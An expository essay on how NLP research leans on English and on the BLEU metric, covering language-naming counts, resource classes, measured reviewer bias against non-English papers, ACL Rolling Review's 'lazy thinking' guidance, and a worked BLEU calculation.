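For many years the usual language model was the n-gram model, which predicts the next word from the previous few by counting word sequences in a body of text. Suppose 600 training sentences describe a dog chasing a cat. English word order is fixed, so the model sees one pattern 600 times. If a language allows subject, verb and object in any order, there are six possible patterns, and if speakers used them equally the model would see each about 100 times. If the word for "cat" also changes form according to its role, the counts are split further. The model therefore learns less from the same amount of text. Some other models represented a word as a set of features, but researchers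 used them less. Khudanpur argued in 2006 that word order inside phrases is stable enough to limit the problem that free word order causes. Transformers avoid the problem by processing the whole input at once, but some versions that need less computation use only a window around each word, and Ruder and colleagues suspect that these may bring it back.

Researchers often make a test for a new language by translating an English one. Translators tend to keep the original's word order and some of its phrasing, so the translated test is closer to English than what native speakers would write unprompted. As a result, a model trained on English scores too high on it.

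The newspaper text of the Penn Treebank is one example of how data selection shapes research, and document length is another. Most test datasets contain sentences or short documents, so designers built models that accept about 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). That is why the code for the film review sentiment example cuts off long reviews. Some models handle long documents efficiently, but Ruder and colleagues found that researchers rarely use them as baselines, so someone who works on contracts or novels has fewer results to compare with.

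A team that wants a Czech sentiment classifier but has no labelled Czech reviews can train a multilingual model on labelled reviews in another language and apply it directly to Czech. Researchers call this zero-shot transfer. The standard protocol trains on English, though several studies have found that another language is generally a better choice. The method that works best with English training data might not work best with German, and researchers who train only on English would not find this out.

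**Conference tracks.** Consider a paper that makes translation both faster and less biased about gender. Its authors must submit it to one track. Reviewers from the translation track may not know what a good fairness result looks like, and reviewers from the ethics track may not care about speed. The authors have a reason to drop half of the work or save it for another paper. Ruder and colleagues would replace the single track with a checklist of dimensions and choose reviewers to cover each one ticked. Their count offers some indirect support, as the combination that did well is one that translation reviewers already understand. (Reviewers may also hold the choice of language itself against a paper, which Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026), in *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, tried to measure.)

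Ruder and colleagues say it is sensible for fairness researchers to use a standard architecture, because it keeps the experiment simpler and makes the result relevant to more people. But the fairness study then inherits any biases the architecture has from being developed on English.

Researchers who depart from the default of English data also have to explain why, which a paper on English question answering can skip. This seems to affect how they write. Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla (2026), in *Beyond Good Intentions*, compared ten papers on multilingual or poorly resourced languages with ten on the same tasks in well-resourced ones, mainly English and Chinese. The first group more often promised broad social results, such as disaster relief or less ethnic tension, even when the contribution was a benchmark for one task. The second group mostly stuck to technical aims. Ousidhoum and colleagues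 criticise the promises, which the papers seldom backed with evidence, but allow that pressure from reviewers may be part of the cause. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that a paper using Hausa data has to be about the language, even if its main contribution is a technique.

### The case for holding the language fixed

Always returning to English data lets a researcher change one thing at a time, and that defence of the default is sound as far as it goes. But the comparison measures what a technique does in one set-up, and the answer carries over to others only if the effect is much the same there. Here are some invented accuracy scores:

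| | Without the technique | With the technique | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 85 | 88 | +3 |
| Another language | 78 | 76 | −2 |

The researcher correctly finds a gain of 3 points in English, but no English experiment, however careful, could reveal the loss of 2 points in the other language. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (the technique) depends on another (the language). Here the interaction is 3 − (−2) = 5 points. If it were zero, the English row would also give the effect in the other language, and the defence would succeed.

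Some differences between languages don't change which method is best. In the table, the plain system scores 7 points lower in the second language, but that alone is no argument against testing in English. If every method loses 7 points, their ranking stays the same, which is Hardt's point about rankings holding even when scores change. Several of the examples that Ruder and colleagues collect don't show a change in ranking. Models scored worse on languages with rich word forms, but that could be true of all the models being compared.

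Other results are real interactions, in which a method's effect depends on the language or the amount of data. Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021) studied pruning, which shrinks a trained model by deleting some of its parameters. In translation for languages with little data, pruning hurt performance on rare phenomena but made the models more robust to text unlike their training data. This pattern did not appear when data were plentiful. Dayanik and Padó (2021) found that some methods for removing gender bias worked better in some languages than in others. In dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it depends on, LSTMs (an older network that reads words in order) transferred less well to languages distant from English than models built on attention, the mechanism inside the transformer. This difference would have been easy to miss in tests on only English and its close relatives.

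Some questions cannot be studied in English at all. Danish, for example, has one possessive that refers to the subject of the sentence and others that refer to somebody else, while English uses "his" or "her" for both. González and colleagues (2020) used constructions of this type to test models for gender bias. This is about as close as the evidence comes to showing a good question that researchers would have missed by defaulting to English.

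The dispute depends mainly on how often a technique's effect reverses outside English, and nobody involved has a figure. Ruder and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate the problem, so the cases show that a technique's effect can depend on the language but are little evidence of how often it does. Using English by default is a good trade-off if one technique in fifty reverses, but if one in four does, much of what the field believes about its techniques is true only of English.

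The proposed remedy, testing in randomly chosen settings, would make individual results harder to interpret. If twenty researchers each test a different technique in a different language, a reader cannot tell whether a good result came from the technique or from an easy language. Over many papers on similar techniques, the errors would tend to cancel and give the field a fair average, but any two papers would be harder to compare. The remedy also depends on which settings count as relevant. For example, someone who weights languages by their number of users would draw English quite often.

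A compromise would be to keep the English experiment and add one language at random. That preserves the comparison with earlier work and gives some chance of revealing each technique's weaknesses in other languages. Averaging the results across languages, however, would hide those weaknesses again. In the table, the average rises from 81.5 to 82.0, so a multilingual benchmark that reported only the average would record an improvement. *Average Is Not Enough* (2023) makes this argument about multilingual evaluation generally, and its case study found linguistic biases in published results. The larger obstacle to the compromise is that the dataset needed for the second experiment doesn't exist for most languages.

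### Naming the language, and counting what each one has

Complaints about the reliance on English are older than the "square one" paper. In 2009, many researchers called their statistical systems language-independent because no one had written any grammar into them. The linguist Emily Bender objected that tests on English could not show that a system was language-independent. A system with no rules of English in it can still be fitted to English, because its designers kept whatever raised the score on English data. Two years later she advised researchers to name the language they studied, especially if it was English. By November 2018 she was reminding computer scientists on Twitter that "natural language" is not a synonym for "English", and in the spring of 2019 several colleagues independently named her advice the Bender Rule.

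Bender explained the rule in The Gradient's *High Resource Languages vs Low Resource Languages* by listing ways English is unusual. It has fairly fixed word order and few forms for each word. It is written with spaces between words, which Chinese, Japanese and Thai are not, so software for those languages must first split the text into words. English also has an enormous amount of text, which favours methods that need that much.

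Bender also collected earlier counts of English at language conferences, and the results vary with the method. For ACL 2008, her own count gave English 63 per cent and Sabrina Mielke's gave 87, because Bender counted studies and Mielke counted papers. Mielke's figure for 2016 was 90 per cent, but the lower figure of 69.4 per cent for 2021 doesn't show that English's share fell, because it covers only papers that used English alone. In Mielke's count, the shares for English and Chinese add up to more than 100 per cent, so a paper that used both languages counted for both.

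In *Do we Name the Languages we Study?*, Ducel, Fort and colleagues (2022) labelled 420 ACL papers by hand, ten from each year between 1979 and 2020. About a third did not name the language they studied when they should have. At LREC, a conference devoted to language resources, the share was about 8 per cent. When they looked for the missing language, it was English every time. An automatic classifier run over the full set of ACL papers found little change in how often papers named their language across four decades, apart from a rise in 2020, the year after Bender's article. One year of data is too little to credit the article with the rise.

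This habit distorts other people's counts, including the best known one. Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, measured how evenly conferences spread their attention by finding which languages each paper mentioned. They turned the mentions for each conference and year into shares, with s for the share of each language, and computed the entropy:

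$$S = -\sum_j s_j \ln s_j$$

Entropy is higher when attention is more even. Two languages with half the mentions each give 0.69, and a split of 90 to 10 gives 0.33. Joshi and colleagues found that entropy rose markedly in the 2010s at ACL and three other conferences, and that LREC and the smaller workshops were the most inclusive. But if a third of ACL papers study English without mentioning it, English had a larger share than the mentions suggest, so the ACL figures overstate the diversity of the research. The rise may well be real, since Ducel and colleagues found that the habit of not naming the language was fairly steady.

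Joshi and colleagues also sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes by the data available for them, using Wikipedia pages for raw text and two large catalogues for labelled datasets. Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Shoulders of Giants*, worked with an updated version that covers 6,419 languages, and counted the datasets and models that the Hugging Face site listed for each. The table sets the original classes beside the newer medians:

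| Class | Examples | Languages (2020) | Speakers (2020) | Median datasets (2024) | Median models (2024) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 0.3 billion | 53 | 171.5 |
| 3 | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion | 147.5 | 443.5 |
| 4 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion | 246 | 881 |
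| 5 | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion | 657 | 2,601 |

In the updated version, 6,135 languages are in class 0. A researcher who picked a random language to add to an English experiment would almost always get one with no data.

Another figure from the 2020 study bears on the interaction argument. Linguists keep a database of the ways languages can differ, such as whether the verb comes before the object. Joshi and colleagues found 1,139 options in it, 549 of which occur only in languages of classes 0 to 2. Nearly half of the recorded variety in grammar is therefore missing from every language with substantial data. It is harder to establish whether this does harm. Amharic has nine such options and Arabic, its relative, has none, and in a test of matching sentences with English the error rate was 60.7 per cent for Amharic and 7.8 for Arabic. But Amharic also has far less data, which could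 explain the gap by itself.

### Counts since 2022

Nobody seems to have repeated the four-dimension labelling on a later ACL, so the newer evidence comes from surveys of single topics. Most of it also shows a reliance on English. In *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (2024), 154 of the papers reviewed used one language, which was English in 148 cases, and another 45 used two or more. English-only papers were thus 74 per cent of the total, close to the share at ACL 2021. *Revealing Trends in Datasets from the 2022 ACL and EMNLP Conferences* (2024) reports that most of the datasets published at those conferences contain English text. This is a weaker finding, because a dataset in English and Hindi would count.

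Even researchers who aim for linguistic diversity rely on familiar languages. *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (2024) examines 110 papers that claim to cover structurally varied languages. The papers used a median of 11 languages. English was the most common, appearing in 63 papers, followed by German, Russian and Finnish. No language of the Americas appeared in more than ten papers. Four papers did not name their languages.

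The newest methods show the same pattern. Many researchers now use one large language model to grade the output of another, which is cheaper than paying people. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a search of the ACL's archive up to November 2025 found 650 papers on the practice, of which 33 dealt with multilingual or poorly resourced settings. The search returned 49 such papers, but the researchers removed 16 after reading them. They did not check the other 601 this way, so the fairer figure is 49 out of 650, about 7.5 per cent. The keywords would also miss a paper about Korean alone. Even with those allowances the share is low, which matters because a model that grades Yoruba badly can make a bad Yoruba system look good.

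English was less dominant in *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research that analyses students' comments on their teachers. English accounted for 89 of the 195 studies with a known language and Chinese for 43, even though the review used only English search terms. It makes sense that researchers who depend on comments from their own students would work in the language those students write. But the review covers 421 studies, and if the ones with no known language are mostly English, as they were at ACL, the English share could be as high as three quarters.

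Models are more unevenly spread across languages than papers are. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), again including Vulić, used archived copies of Hugging Face from 2020 to 2025 to count models for 6,003 languages. The Gini coefficient was 0.910, or 0.966 for models built for a single language. English gained up to 50,000 new models in a year, while the languages at the bottom gained about four each. Demand explains only part of this gap, since the number of speakers accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation between languages that had any models. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. These counts of uploads are weak evidence about the research behind the models. Many English models are probably small variations on one another, so English's lead in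 number may be larger than any advantage a user would notice.

Papers on fairness in multilingual models were scarce in 2021, but there are now more than a handful, though the field as a whole has also grown. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) surveys 106 of them, together with 124 benchmarks for testing fairness. The studies mostly use familiar languages. About 64 per cent of their language choices were Indo-European, and about 70 per cent came from the 25 or so languages in the top two of Joshi's classes.

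## How reviewers treat papers on languages other than English

Paper counts show which languages researchers choose, but not why. Convenience might explain much of the reliance on English, but reviewers might also enforce it. If reviewers ask more of a paper on Korean than of one on English, English becomes the safer choice even for a researcher with excellent Korean data.

In April 2026, Barkhordar and colleagues published the first systematic measurement of language-of-study bias, which means judging a paper by the language it studies rather than by its scientific merit. Their definition covers both undeserved praise and undeserved criticism.

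### Finding the biased comments

Whether a comment is unfair depends on what the paper claims. Asking for English experiments is reasonable if the authors say their method works for any language, but not if they set out only to study Korean word forms. The annotators therefore had access to the whole paper as well as the reviews.

Biased comments are rare, so Barkhordar and colleagues had language models pick out likely cases from reviews for three recent conferences. They also included comments about language that the models considered fair. At least three researchers labelled each of 534 passages. Of the 529 they could judge, they labelled 439 unbiased, 73 negatively biased and 17 positively biased. Their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed on 89 passages, often because a reviewer had asked for more languages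 along with more datasets, or because the paper had left its own scope unclear.

Barkhordar and colleagues then tested six large language models on the same passages, giving each model the paper's title and abstract and the full review. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a macro-F1 of 87.4, compared with 30.2 for always answering "no bias". It misclassified 34 of the 529 passages, missing bias more often than it flagged bias that wasn't there. They then ran it on 15,645 reviews of 7,906 papers, from six conferences and reviewing rounds between 2023 and 2025.

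| What the paper studies | Papers | Reviews | Reviews with a biased comment | Negative | Positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English only | 6,152 | 12,125 | 45 (0.37%) | 43 | 2 |
| One other language | 350 | 676 | 100 (14.8%) | 71 | 31 |
| Chinese only (included in the row above) | 178 | 352 | 37 (10.5%) | 31 | 6 |
| Several named languages | 903 | 1,913 | 80 (4.2%) | 51 | 31 |
| Several languages, not named | 333 | 595 | 2 (0.3%) | 1 | 1 |
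| No natural language | 168 | 336 | 1 (0.3%) | 1 | 0 |

(A few reviews contain both kinds of comment.)

The rate for papers on a single language other than English is about 40 times the rate for papers on English. Of these languages, only Chinese has a large sample. Greek and Bengali are both at 25 per cent, but Greek has only 12 reviews, so one review more or less would move its rate by eight percentage points.

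### Four kinds of negative comment

Barkhordar and colleagues sorted the negative comments they had labelled by hand into four groups:

- **Demanding more languages.** One reviewer objected that the authors had tested a method only on Chinese, and not on other languages written without spaces.
- **Dismissing the impact.** The reviewer accepts that the work is sound but thinks too few people will care about it, or that a new language adds nothing new.
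- **Questioning the choice of language.** "Why restricting it to Sanskrit?" asked one reviewer.
- **Requiring English.** The reviewer wants English data or English results before believing the rest.

They also had the model sort the negative comments in the full set of reviews, which allows a comparison between English papers and the others:

| Kind of comment | Labelled by hand | English papers (43 comments) | One other language (69 comments) |
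| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demanding more languages | 62% | 93% | 65% |
| Dismissing the impact | 16% | 2% | 19% |
| Questioning the choice of language | 12% | 5% | 6% |
| Requiring English | 9% | 0% | 10% |

Reviewers' most common complaint, that a paper should test more languages, appeared about 40 times in reviews of English papers and about 45 times in reviews of papers on one other language, although there were 18 times as many reviews of English papers. The complaint is therefore not a preference for English. When a reviewer makes it about an English paper, it pushes against the English default, even if it is unfair to that paper.

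Barkhordar and colleagues' definition of bias also makes the comparison uneven. They instruct the model to treat a request for more languages as fair if the paper claims to be general or does not clearly limit its scope. Papers on Korean nearly always name the language, but Ducel and colleagues found that many papers on English do not. Those papers set no limit on their scope, so a request for other languages counts as fair. The same request can then count as bias against a Korean paper but not against an English one. The very low rate for papers that call themselves multilingual without naming any languages fits this explanation, though Barkhordar and colleagues suggest others, including that such papers avoid criticism by being vague. They do not report how many requests for more languages the model judged fair, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the definition.

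Comments that question the choice of language or dismiss the work's impact are better evidence of a double standard, because they depend less on how a paper describes its scope. By the model's count, reviewers made about 17 such comments in 676 reviews of papers on a single language other than English (roughly one in 40), and 3 in 12,125 reviews of English papers (roughly one in 4,000). The counts are small, but differences in how papers describe their scope probably don't explain the whole gap.

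Some reviewers err in the other direction, praising a paper's choice of language and ignoring its method and results. Such praise made up nearly a third of the biased comments on papers about a single language other than English. The way papers are written sometimes encourages it. Ousidhoum and colleagues read 100 papers on multilingual research and poorly resourced languages, and found that 55 per cent named serving a community as a goal, 48 per cent named reducing inequality, and 42 per cent relied on weak evidence, such as anecdotes or self-citations. Reviewers who praise only the language leave such claims unchecked. Doubts about a paper's promised benefits may therefore be correct, and are not necessarily a sign of bias against its language.

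Most reviews of these papers contain neither kind of comment. The model found nothing biased in 576 of the 676. From an author's side the risk looks larger, since one paper gets several reviews. About 10.5 per cent of the reviews contained a negative comment, so if three reviewers acted independently, the chance of at least one such comment would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.105)^3 \approx 0.28$$

The real figure is probably lower, because the comments are likely to cluster on the same papers.

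### How much the figures can support

Because the model was looking for something rare, even a low error rate could distort the result. If it wrongly flagged just one in 300 reviews of English papers, that would account for 40 of the 45 it flagged. The true rate for English could be close to zero, or higher than 0.37 per cent if the model missed many cases, so the "40 times" figure is unreliable. The rate for other languages is more reliable. On the hand-labelled passages, which Barkhordar and colleagues had selected to be difficult, the model wrongly flagged at most 16 of 439 fair comments. At that rate it would wrongly flag about 25 of 676 reviews, so most of the 100 it flagged would still be correct.

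The sample probably hides some bias, because public reviews come mostly from accepted papers whose authors and reviewers agreed to share the reviews. If biased comments help get papers rejected, the worst cases are missing. The sample also misses any researcher who expects unfair reviews for work on Sanskrit and studies English instead.

The type of paper may also explain part of the difference between languages. Reviews of papers presenting datasets contained a negative comment 2.2 per cent of the time, against 0.7 per cent for papers presenting new models. A dataset has to be in some language, so reviewers notice the choice, and work on smaller languages may consist more often of datasets. But the type of paper can't explain the whole difference, because even a group made up entirely of dataset papers would then have a rate of 2.2 per cent, far below the 10.5 per cent for papers on a single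 language other than English.

The most important limitation is that Barkhordar and colleagues did not measure whether the comments changed any decisions. The best evidence on decisions comes from *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023), which used the conference's internal records, including those of rejected papers, to test which features of a submission predicted the decision on it. Preprinting a paper and the authors' complaints about its reviews both did. Studying a language other than English did not have a statistically significant effect (p = 0.17, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six).

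That result is evidence against a large penalty, but it doesn't rule out a modest one, and ACL 2023 was not a typical conference. The organisers tried to give papers on other languages a reviewer who had said they could judge work on that language, and managed it for 64 per cent of 1,167 such reviews. Those reviewers rated a paper's soundness at 3 or more out of 5 about 11 percentage points more often than reviewers without the language did, and authors complained about their reviews less. Reviewers without the language were, if anything, more confident in their judgements. The matching may have prevented unfairness that happens elsewhere, or people may be kinder to work on languages they care about. The organisers did not assign reviewers at random, so their data can't separate the two explanations.

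### Is English gaining ground?

The 6,152 English papers make up 78 per cent of the 7,906, while the hand count of talks at ACL 2021 gave 69.4 per cent. The difference may not reflect a rise, because the two figures come from different methods and different sets of papers. Barkhordar and colleagues used a model to label papers from their titles, abstracts and reviews, with instructions to assume English when a paper named no language but used a well-known English benchmark. In a check on 100 papers, the model got 93 right, but it labelled both of the papers that involved no natural language as English. Their set also covers several conferences and depends on who agreed to share reviews.

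A third method gives a different estimate. When submitting to ACL 2023, authors declared the languages they studied, and the organisers used this to assign reviewers. About one in ten of the reviews assigned this way went to a paper whose authors had listed a language other than English, though some authors may have skipped the question. The estimates differ so much over a few years that English's share of language research could have risen or fallen since 2021.

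### The warning against lazy thinking

The field's main remedy is a warning to reviewers from ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for most large natural language processing conferences. It gives them a list of "lazy thinking" objections, which often sound like valid criticism but aren't. One is that a method was tested only on a language other than English, so it might not generalise. ACL Rolling Review responds that the same is true of research tested only on English, and that work on a single language has practical and theoretical value. Other entries cover complaints that a topic is too niche or that a result does not beat the state of the art. ACL Rolling Review also tells reviewers that they probably judge papers against a "prototype" from their own subfield, and should adjust their expectations before reading closely.

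Since October 2024, authors have been able to report reviews that rely on these objections to area chairs, the researchers who oversee a batch of papers and recommend decisions. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* (2024) ask chairs to look for such reviews and contact the reviewer while there is still time for a correction. Since May 2025, ACL Rolling Review can also bar "highly irresponsible" reviewers from submitting their own papers in the next round. Its examples are reviews that are extremely short, rude or written by a language model, so a polite request for English experiments would be unlikely to qualify.

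At ACL 2023, authors flagged 12.9 per cent of all reviews, and 678 of the 2,782 problems they reported, or 24 per cent, concerned "lazy thinking". That figure combines objections about language with "not novel", "not surprising", "too simple" and "not SOTA", and Rogers and colleagues give no separate number for language. It also depends on the judgement of authors, who complained mostly about reviews with low scores. Area chairs recorded dealing with the complaints in at least 31 per cent of the submissions, and the true share may be higher because the forms were clumsy.

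Lazy thinking is hard to recognise. Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LazyReview: A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, collected criticisms from reviews from 2022 and had two doctoral students with reviewing experience sort them by type of objection. When the students worked from the official list, their agreement was only 0.31 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Fuller descriptions raised it to 0.38, and worked examples raised it to 0.52. Annotators who had not helped to write the descriptions improved similarly, from 0.32 to 0.48. If two people concentrating on the task disagree this often, a tired reviewer is unlikely to notice lazy thinking in their own reviews.

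The finished dataset has 500 labelled passages. In one, a reviewer doubted a paper because it used only German data. The most common objection, however, was an unjustified request for extra experiments. Demands for more languages are a special case of this, which suggests that part of what Barkhordar and colleagues measured is reviewers' general habit of asking for more experiments.

Purkayastha and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which people rewrote reviews, some with notes pointing out the lazy thinking in them and some without. Judges found the reviews rewritten with notes more comprehensive and easier to act on. This is the best evidence that an intervention helps, but the experiment tested specific feedback on a specific review. Most reviewers get only a general warning in a long document, and 13.4 per cent of those who answered the ACL 2023 survey said they would probably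 never have time for training in any format.

There is no evidence yet that the warning works. ACL Rolling Review adopted the list in 2021, and all the biased comments that Barkhordar and colleagues found were written after that. The rate of negative comments was highest in 2023 and slightly lower afterwards, but the mix of conferences changed over those three years. Without comparable figures from before the warning, it is unclear whether it greatly reduced such comments or had no effect.

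ACL Rolling Review's reviewers now have less time to follow its guidance on papers about languages other than English. The service received 17,087 submissions in May 2026, up from 10,518 in January, while the number of reviewers grew only from 8,633 to 10,636. Its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) limits the papers it reviews to the number its reviewers can handle. The service has also begun to offer reviewers REVAS, a program that comments on their drafts. Since May, REVAS has checked for 10 of the 17 objections then on the list, but not the one about languages other than English. Adding that check, which involves judging whether a reviewer's request is fair, looks feasible even though REVAS reads only the review and not the paper. When Barkhordar and colleagues withheld the title and abstract, Gemini still scored 83.2 on macro-F1, about four points less than with them.

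A better test of the bias itself may come from new data-sharing rules. Since May 2026, ACL Rolling Review has been collecting scores, revised reviews and authors' complaints from people who agree to donate them, and it may publish the records of rejected papers two years after submission. From 2028, researchers could use these records to compare papers that received these comments with similar papers that did not, and see which ones the conferences rejected.

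## BLEU in machine translation research

Reviewers can keep a field using the same metric, just as they can keep it using the same language. In machine translation the metric was BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy), which four IBM researchers introduced in 2002. Nearly every translation paper reported it for the next two decades, although researchers knew its faults and kept proposing replacements.

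### How the score works

A sentence has many correct translations, so BLEU measures how much a system's output overlaps with a reference translation written by a person, rather than checking for an exact match. It counts the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that the two share, from single words up to runs of four.

Suppose the reference is "The minister resigned on Monday after the party lost the election", and a system produces "The minister stepped down on Monday after the party was defeated at the polls". Ignoring capitals, the calculation goes like this:

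1. Count the matches. The output has 14 words, and 8 of them match the reference. A word can match only as often as it occurs in the reference, a rule known as clipping. Both sentences contain "the" three times, so all three count, but an output of "the the the the the" would get three matches instead of five.
2. Divide by the number of n-grams in the output, which gives a precision for each length. Here it is 8/14 for single words, 5/13 for pairs, 3/12 for runs of three and 2/11 for runs of four.
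3. Take the geometric mean, by multiplying the four precisions and taking the fourth root. If any precision is zero, the whole score is zero.
4. Apply the brevity penalty. Precision alone would favour a system that wrote only the few words it was sure of, so an output shorter than the reference loses marks.

With c for the length of the output, r for the length of the reference and p for the precisions:

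$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\ e^{1 - r/c}\right) \times \left(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

The output is longer than the reference, so it has no penalty, and its score is 0.32. Papers usually multiply by 100 and would print 32. Two worse outputs show how little that number means for one sentence:

| Output | Precisions (1 to 4 words) | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The minister stepped down on Monday after the party was defeated at the polls | 8/14, 5/13, 3/12, 2/11 | 1 | 32 |
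| The minister resigned on Monday after the party won the election | 10/11, 8/10, 6/9, 5/8 | 1 | 74 |
| on Monday after the party | 5/5, 4/4, 3/3, 2/2 | 0.30 | 30 |

The second output gets the election result backwards and scores more than twice as high as the good translation. The third is a fragment and scores almost the same as the good one.

BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets, where it pools match counts over hundreds of sentences and many accidents of wording cancel out. They also allowed several reference translations, so that "resigned" and "stepped down" could both match, though many test sets have only one. BLEU can still rank two systems correctly if paraphrases lower both scores by about the same amount.

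When BLEU was introduced in 2002, the alternative was to pay people to judge translations. Once a reference translation existed, BLEU cost almost nothing to compute and gave the same score every time. It also roughly agreed with human judges about the systems of that time, and it suited the shared-data contests that DARPA had made common. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), a thesis, adds that BLEU works for any language and that years of published scores left a record of progress. Researchers also came to use BLEU while building systems, since training software can keep whichever version of a model has the highest BLEU score.

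### What 769 papers reported

In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) measured how much the field relied on BLEU. They searched the titles of papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2010 to 2020 for "MT" or "translation", and kept the 769 papers that compared the quality of at least two systems. For each, they recorded which metrics it used, whether people judged the translations, whether it tested for statistical significance, and whether it copied scores from earlier papers.

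BLEU appeared in 98.8 per cent of the papers. In 74.3 per cent, it was used with no other metric and no human evaluation. That share was 82.1 per cent for 2019 and 2020, which implies about 71 per cent for the years before. At most 18 per cent of the papers from 2019 and 2020 therefore included human judgements of overall quality. The real share was probably lower, because some of the papers that went beyond BLEU would only have added a second metric.

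Significance tests, which check whether a difference could be due to chance, also became rarer. The share of papers running one peaked at 65 per cent in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. To show why the tests matter, Marie and colleagues took the output of a strong Japanese-to-English system and replaced one sentence with a single word repeated 10,000 times. That one change lowered BLEU from 25.5 to 18.7, but a significance test found no reliable difference between the two versions.

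Before 2015, machine translation papers rarely included competitors' scores copied from earlier papers, but nearly 40 per cent did in 2019 and 2020. Copying saves the work of rebuilding a competitor's system, but it rules out a significance test, which needs the competitor's translations. It also assumes that both teams calculated BLEU in the same way. When Marie and colleagues rescored one set of Japanese-to-English translations after routine changes in how software splits words and handles punctuation, the BLEU score rose from 25.5 to 27.8 without any improvement in the translations. A standard scoring program, SacreBLEU, has been available since 2018, but many papers still did not use it.

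Of the papers from 2019 and 2020, 38 (17.4 per cent) relied on BLEU alone, skipped significance tests, copied scores without using SacreBLEU, and compared systems that had used different data. Their evidence could not show that their methods were better than the ones they beat, though they may have been.

### Why better metrics did not replace it

Researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics during the same decade, most of them in the yearly contests run by WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. The designers had shown that their metrics agreed with human judges better than BLEU did. Yet 89 per cent of the metrics never appeared in a translation paper at the conferences Marie and colleagues searched, apart from the papers that proposed them. Only two, RIBES and chrF, appeared in more than two papers.

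The choice of metric could change which system came first. At WMT in 2020, a Japanese-to-English system called NiuTrans scored 1.1 BLEU points higher than its nearest rival, a margin most papers would have treated as a clear improvement. The rival scored very slightly higher on ChrF, which counts shared runs of characters instead of words, and the human judges also ranked it first.

Marie and colleagues suggest that authors kept BLEU so that they could compare their results with older tables, and because they felt they knew what a one-point difference meant. The first reason is weaker than it looks because the calculation varied so much between papers. Authors also seem to have been wrong about what a one-point difference meant. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, note that researchers commonly treat a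 gain of 0.5 BLEU points as meaningful. In their data, two systems had to differ by about 3 points before there was an 80 per cent chance that human judges would find a significant difference.

Some reviewers also expected BLEU. In a public collection of reviews from ACL 2017, one reviewer was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported a rival metric, METEOR, without BLEU. Marie and colleagues write that some reviewers ask authors to drop other metrics. Nobody seems to have counted how common such reviews are.

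The number of replacements was itself an obstacle, because an author who gave up BLEU for one of 108 alternatives would have had almost nobody to compare results with, even if the new metric was better. Everyone would have had to switch to the same metric at about the same time, and no one had the authority to choose it. Authors could have avoided this problem with little extra work by reporting a second metric alongside BLEU, so the rise in BLEU-only papers is harder to excuse.

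### What BLEU may have steered researchers away from

Marie and colleagues recorded how papers measured quality but not which research questions the papers addressed. Their figures are good evidence of a narrow standard of proof. The idea that this standard also narrowed the research is mostly conjecture, although some of BLEU's blind spots follow directly from its formula.

BLEU gives little weight to meaning that runs across sentences. If an earlier sentence makes clear that the minister is a woman and the system then writes "he", the score falls by roughly as much as for any other wrong word. A researcher who corrected every such pronoun might gain only a fraction of a point and have trouble publishing. That would discourage work on translating whole documents, but such work still appeared. Marie and colleagues single out two 2020 papers on document-level translation for using exactly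 the same prepared data, which was rare.

Languages with rich word forms raise a similar problem. Finnish "talossa" means "in the house" and "talosta" means "from the house". If a system picks the wrong one, BLEU treats it like an unrelated word, and every longer word sequence that contains it also fails to match. A method that chose better words but still got their endings wrong would therefore show no gain. ChrF gives partial credit because the two forms share most of their letters. Marie and colleagues also observed that translation papers kept using the same language pairs and almost always translated from or into English. BLEU is probably not the main reason, since papers on sentiment analysis, which don't use BLEU, relied on English just as heavily.

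The case against BLEU is weaker still for literary style. BLEU favours wording close to the reference over a freer version that might read better, but human evaluation can miss style too. At WMT in 2025, professional annotators marked errors and then scored each passage, and literary texts received the highest scores. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) offer two explanations in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. The organisers had selected the news and speech texts for difficulty but not the literary ones, and a translation without errors may still lose the author's voice.

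There is firmer evidence that researchers neglected questions about the metric itself. BLEU pools its counts across the whole test set, which gives long sentences more weight. In *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024) instead scored each sentence and averaged the scores. On data from WMT 2023, this raised the correlation with expert judgements from 0.43 to 0.78. Only one of the 345 recent papers they checked had used the average. The size of the gain may be specific to that data, since in 2025 pooled and averaged BLEU agreed with human judges about equally well. Even so, hardly anyone had looked into averaging in two decades.

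### Learned metrics

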